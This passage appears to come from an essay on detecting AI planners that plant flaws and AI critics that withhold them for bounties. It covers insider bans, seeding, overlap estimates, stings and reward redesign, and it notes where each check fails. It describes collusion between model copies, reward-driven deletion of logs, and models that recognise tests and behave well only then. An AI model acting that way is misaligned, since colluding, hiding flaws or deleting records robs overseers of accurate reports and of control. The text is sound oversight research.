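Confirming a flaw shows that it is real, but not whether the author planted it or whether the critic is withholding others. To detect planting or withholding, the overseer has to look at who reported the flaw, how it got into the work and how many other flaws an honest critic would have found.

### Refusing to pay insiders

The easiest check is to refuse to pay people who could have planted the flaw. Under its bounty terms, last updated on 20 November 2026, Microsoft won't pay its employees, their parents, siblings, spouses or children, or anyone who lives with them. It also excludes people who worked for it in the previous six months, including contractors with access to its corporate network. The *Terms and Conditions* of Colony, which makes blockchain software, exclude a similar list of relatives. Under Apple's *Terms and Conditions*,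 former employees, contractors and interns must wait 18 months, or longer if the report relates to their old work.

Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program* has the most direct rule: a claimant "must not have written the buggy code" or helped contribute it. Volunteers write some of Mozilla's software, so banning only employees would miss some authors.

None of these rules covers friends, so a Microsoft engineer's old classmate can collect a bounty that the engineer's brother can't. Colony reserves the right to verify eligibility, and Microsoft requires tax forms before it pays, which makes false names harder to use. But a tax form doesn't identify anyone the recipient shares the money with.

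An engineer could also plant a flaw, resign and report it once the waiting period ends. If there is a 0.5% chance each day that someone else reports the flaw, it has about a 40% chance of going unreported for six months but only a 6% chance for 18. According to Computer Weekly's *Bug bounties not a silver bullet, Katie Moussouris warns*, hiring managers worried that rewards of $250,000 and a six-month wait would tempt staff to leave. A longer wait would reduce both problems, but it would also keep out honest people who know the code well.

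Another Mozilla rule works even if nobody knows who planted the flaw. Mozilla reserves seven days for its own automated tools to find a reported bug, such as one introduced by a recent change. An allied critic who reports a planted flaw on the first day still loses the bounty if the tools find it that week. A careful author would run similar tools first and plant a flaw they miss.

Eligibility rules do little about hoarding. Microsoft bans critics from using "the threat of withholding, selling, or publicly disclosing a vulnerability" to demand more money, but a critic can wait for a higher reward without threatening anyone.

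### Tracing where a flaw came from

Software teams usually keep a history of who changed each line and when. Suppose the hospital plan's history shows that the author deleted the pharmacy copy on Tuesday evening, and a critic reported step 140 on Wednesday morning. One such case could easily be a coincidence, but a repeated pattern would be harder to explain. The manager could watch for an unusually high rate of new flaws in each author's changes. Ozment thought such a rate might expose a company planting bugs in its own patches.

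The manager could also count how often each critic reports each author's flaws. Suppose ten equally skilled critics review every plan and have reported 12 flaws by one author. The chance that a particular critic would report six or more of them by luck is about 1 in 1,800. But if the hospital has 50 authors, there are 500 possible pairs, and the chance that at least one looks this suspicious by luck is about one in four. A critic who specialises in databases may also report many flaws by an author who writes the database steps, without any collusion. The manager can use the count to decide whom to investigate, but it can't prove collusion, and it won't catch a pair who collude only once.

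The history is less useful against hoarding because it shows when a flaw entered the work, not when the critic found it. A burst of reports about old flaws just after a reward increase would be suspicious but, like the jump at Google, hard to interpret.

With AI systems, the overseer can save all the planner's drafts and the critic's notes, which might show that the critic found a flaw long before reporting it. But the records may have gaps. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, points out that proving a log is unaltered doesn't prove it is complete, and cites a study in which AI agents deleted records of their own actions, sometimes unprompted when this raised their reward. The overseer should store the records where neither system can change them.

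### Penalties and stings

Ozment proposes quality-based pay, legal penalties and stings, which work mostly by making collusion riskier for the employee. A bounty programme makes quality-based pay easier because it gives a company quick feedback on its engineers' work. In a sting, the company's security officers pose as outside testers and try to persuade engineers to plant flaws.

If one in twenty such offers comes from a security officer, and an engineer who accepts a fake offer loses $200,000, then accepting a stranger's offer costs an engineer $10,000 on average. The sting doesn't deter an engineer who already has a trusted partner, and honest staff may resent being tricked, so Ozment was probably right to doubt that his remedies could remove the risk completely.

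A developer can easily run thousands of stings on an AI planner, changing the wording of the offer each time. If the planner accepts, the developer has found a serious problem, but if it refuses, it may have recognised the test. Stings would also miss planners that learned from a shared reward to plant flaws, because those planners never needed an offer.

### Adding known flaws

An overseer can also test a critic by *seeding*, which means secretly adding flaws to the work and counting how many the critic reports. Suppose the hospital manager has an engineer add ten flaws to the plan, and the critic reports eight of them along with 24 others. If the added flaws are as hard to find as the author's, the critic found about 80% of both kinds. The plan therefore had about 24/0.8 = 30 flaws before seeding, and about six of those remain unreported.

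*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces this method to a 1972 report by Mills at IBM and cites a common objection, that added flaws are much easier to find than natural ones. If the critic found 80% of the added flaws but only half of the author's, the plan had 48 of the author's flaws, and 24 are still undetected.

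Seeding makes hoarding risky because the critic doesn't know which flaws the manager added. A critic who found eight of ten added flaws but withheld half of all findings would report only about four of them. However, an AI critic can also report few flaws because it missed the rest. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on files with up to nine security flaws, and in files with nine, they typically found only three or four. Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws in C files with one flaw each, but 46% in those with nine. *MultiVulnBench*, by Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues, found a similar decline in a test of 20,000 files.

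These results also suggest that adding many flaws could make an AI critic miss more of the real ones, so the manager should probably add only one or two to each part of the plan.

Seeding can expose planted flaws, though less directly. An allied critic who hasn't read the plan may report an obscure planted flaw and miss several easy ones that the manager added. The critic can avoid suspicion by searching the plan properly, but then the scheme takes more work.

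In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024) proposed adding flaws to bounty programmes to keep people searching, as Truebit does with forced errors. The company knows the artificial bug is there and pays a reward for finding it. In their model, one artificial bug is enough to get the full benefit. It helps most when real bugs are likely to exist, when finding them is very valuable, or when the budget for rewards is small.

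In one example, two researchers each have a search cost between 0 and 1, and the company has a budget of 0.5. There is a 50% chance that a real bug exists, each researcher who searches has a 50% chance of finding it, and finding it is worth 2 to the company. Without an artificial bug, each researcher has at most a 12% chance of searching. With one, the company can raise that chance to 22% on the same budget, and its average net benefit rises from 0.088 to 0.111. If the budget were above about 0.94, the artificial bug would add nothing.

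Gersbach and colleagues' model doesn't include collusion or hoarding, but they note that artificial bugs can show how many people are searching and how far they have got. They also suggest giving priority to reports from researchers who found the artificial bug. A critic colluding with an author would then have to do some real searching to get their planted flaw reviewed quickly.

Seeding also makes it possible to sell critics the locations of the added flaws. The engineer who adds them knows where they are, and the author could find them by comparing the altered plan with the original. The manager has to keep the altered plan away from the author and remove every added flaw before anyone uses the plan. Critics may also suspect her of claiming that a real flaw was a planted one so that she can pay them less. To address this, Gersbach and colleagues propose that the company publish a coded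 record of the artificial bug in advance. Nobody can read the record until the company unlocks it, and nobody can change it once it is published.

An AI critic might learn to recognise the added flaws without a leak. Larger models were better at spotting altered code in McAleese and colleagues' tests.

### Estimating what is left from overlap

An overseer can also estimate the number of unreported flaws without adding any, by comparing what two critics found. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. Suppose one critic reports 20 flaws and another independently reports 15, with 10 in common. The second critic found half of the first critic's flaws, and so probably found about half of all the flaws. The estimated total is

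20 × 15/10 = 30.

The critics have reported 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain.

The calculation assumes that finding one flaw gives no information about who will find another, and that critics report everything they find. The table shows what happens when critics break these assumptions. Except where noted, the plan has 30 flaws, and the critics have found the same 25.

| What happens | Reported by A | Reported by B | In common | Estimated unreported | Actually unreported |
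|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, independent critics | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 more flaws that neither critic can see | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Critics divide most of their shared findings | 16 | 10 | 1 | 135 | 5 |
| A holds back half of its findings at random | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| A holds back only what B missed | 10 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| A also reports 10 planted flaws that B missed | 30 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

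Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, because flaws that neither critic can see don't affect the overlap. If the critics divide up the findings, the estimate is far too high, and they have an honest reason to do this when only the first report of a flaw earns a bounty. The manager can prevent this by collecting both lists before either critic sees the other's, and by paying both critics for shared findings. But paying for duplicates makes planting more profitable, so she might pay for them only in occasional audits.

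The method works well against a critic who withholds flaws at random but badly against one who chooses them carefully. A critic has the most to gain by withholding flaws that rivals are unlikely to find, and leaving out those same flaws makes the review look complete.

Two critics are too few for this method, even if both are honest. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of it on reviews by NASA software professionals, using documents with known defects. The estimates were usually too low, and the method was unreliable with fewer than four reviewers. With four or five, the best versions had a typical error of 5% to 16%. The simple formula also gives no estimate if the critics have no findings in common, because it divides by zero.

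Running four AI critics is cheap, but there is little evidence that the method works well with them. Theodoro mentions an attempt to count labelling errors with AI judges, but the ranges it produced were too wide to improve on a simple count. Theodoro's own study estimated how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. In the main test, the range included the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. But in simulations where the logs were somewhat more likely to miss actions that a third record couldn't see, the range included the true number only 19% of the time and was hardly any wider. A critic who selectively withholds flaws could cause a similar error, which the overseer couldn't detect from the estimate.

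### Critics from different developers

Using models from several developers may not make critics much more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two responses and measured the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The correlation averaged 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

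The correlation between leading models and smaller open-weight ones (models that anyone can download) was only 0.07. Six leading models provided about as much evidence as 1.9 fully independent judges, and adding five open-weight models raised this to 3.8. The open-weight models made more mistakes, but that matters less if the overseer confirms every flaw before paying, because a false alarm then only wastes the overseer's time.

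*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a stronger reason to avoid a critic from the planner's own developer. AI judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own developer, because the judges marked wrong answers as right when they would have made the same mistake.

Adding human critics may bring more independence than adding another leading model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Forecasting and judging responses are different tasks from finding flaws, so none of these figures measures how many planted flaws a mixed group would catch.

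### Running the same model twice

An overseer can have an AI critic review the same plan again under different rules with no memory of the first review, which isn't possible with a person. The hospital manager could give the critic the plan in many fresh sessions. In half of them she says that this is the only round of review, and in the other half she offers to pay for later rounds too. If the critic reports an average of 12 flaws in the first case and four in the second, it is probably holding findings back. The tendency to miss flaws in crowded files affects both cases equally, so it can't explain the difference.

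She can test the planner similarly, by comparing the drafts it writes when it expects a paid critic with those it writes when it doesn't. But if training has made planting a habit, the planner may plant flaws in both cases. The developer should then compare the planner with a version saved before it trained with the critic. An increase from four flaws per plan to nine, mostly of types this critic catches, would be strong evidence of planting or something equally harmful.

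These comparisons require many runs and someone other than the allied critic to count the flaws. They also fail if a model recognises the test and behaves well until it is over.

### Changing what earns a reward

Detection matters less if the schemes don't increase the reward. One option is to reward the planner only for its first draft. If the draft earns 10 points minus 1 for each flaw, a draft with three flaws earns 7, even if the planner later repairs them all.

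The allied critic shouldn't set this score, since it could help the planner by keeping quiet. A separate reviewer could check one draft in five and deduct 5 points per flaw, which keeps the average penalty at 1 point. The planner still benefits from any flaw the reviewer misses, and scoring the first draft doesn't stop a critic from hoarding flaws.

Another option is to pay critics for a thorough search instead of for each flaw. Moussouris favours penetration testing, in which a company hires professionals to attack its systems. She called it a lower-risk way to find flaws, partly because the testers sign confidentiality agreements. Critics paid an agreed fee earn nothing extra from planted flaws or spaced-out reports, but they also have less reason to search hard.

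Seeding can give critics a reason not to withhold flaws. The manager could add ten flaws of her own and pay $1,000 for a review plus $50 for each of those ten that the critic reports, with nothing for the author's own flaws. A critic who can't tell them apart has to report everything at once to be sure of the full $1,500, and the author can't raise the payment by planting more. But a critic who learns to recognise the manager's flaws could report only those and still collect the full amount, and one who gets the list from an insider needn't search at all.

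### When the planner and critic are copies

If the planner and critic are copies of one model, several of these checks stop working. There may be no message or payment to trace, and a sting does little good if the copies can predict each other without making a deal. A rule like Mozilla's would disqualify the critic, which may be the best option if another capable model is available.

Overlap between copies is especially misleading. If two copies each report the same 20 flaws, the formula gives 20 × 20/20 = 20, so no flaws seem to be missing. Small differences between copies don't solve this. When Hossain and colleagues added a second version of a judge that differed only in the random starting point of its training, it added about a tenth as much evidence as an independent judge would. Looking for contradictions has a similar weakness. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*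 (2026) reports that shared errors produce no contradictions when they are consistent with each other.

The checks most likely to keep working use something that the copies didn't produce. Flaws added by a person or a very different model can reveal blind spots, as long as the critic can't tell that they are tests. Comparison runs also still work, because they measure how the same model behaves when the rewards change. Rewarding the first draft and thorough criticism separately removes the direct incentive to plant or withhold flaws, unless each copy values the other's reward as much as its own.

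| Check | Against planted flaws | Against withheld flaws | Main weakness | With copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barring insiders | Yes, if the link is known | No | Friends and false names | Rules out the critic |
| Tracing | Over many flaws | Sometimes, from dates | One-off schemes, incomplete logs | Weak |
| Stings | Against deals with strangers | Against agreements to keep quiet | Trusted partners, recognised tests | Weak |
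| Adding known flaws | Indirectly | Yes | Leaks, flaws that are too easy | Works if the copies can't recognise them |
| Overlap | Weak hint only | Only if withholding is random | Shared blind spots | Fails |
| Critics from different developers | Makes planting less profitable | Yes, if they find the same flaws | Leading models share errors | Works if they replace or join the copies |
| Comparison runs | Yes | Yes | Recognised tests | Works |
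| Rewarding the first draft | Reduces the incentive | No | Flaws that the scorer misses | Works if the copies don't value each other's reward |
| Paying for thorough search | Removes the bounty | Removes the reason to wait | Critics who look only for added flaws | Works if the copies can't recognise added flaws |
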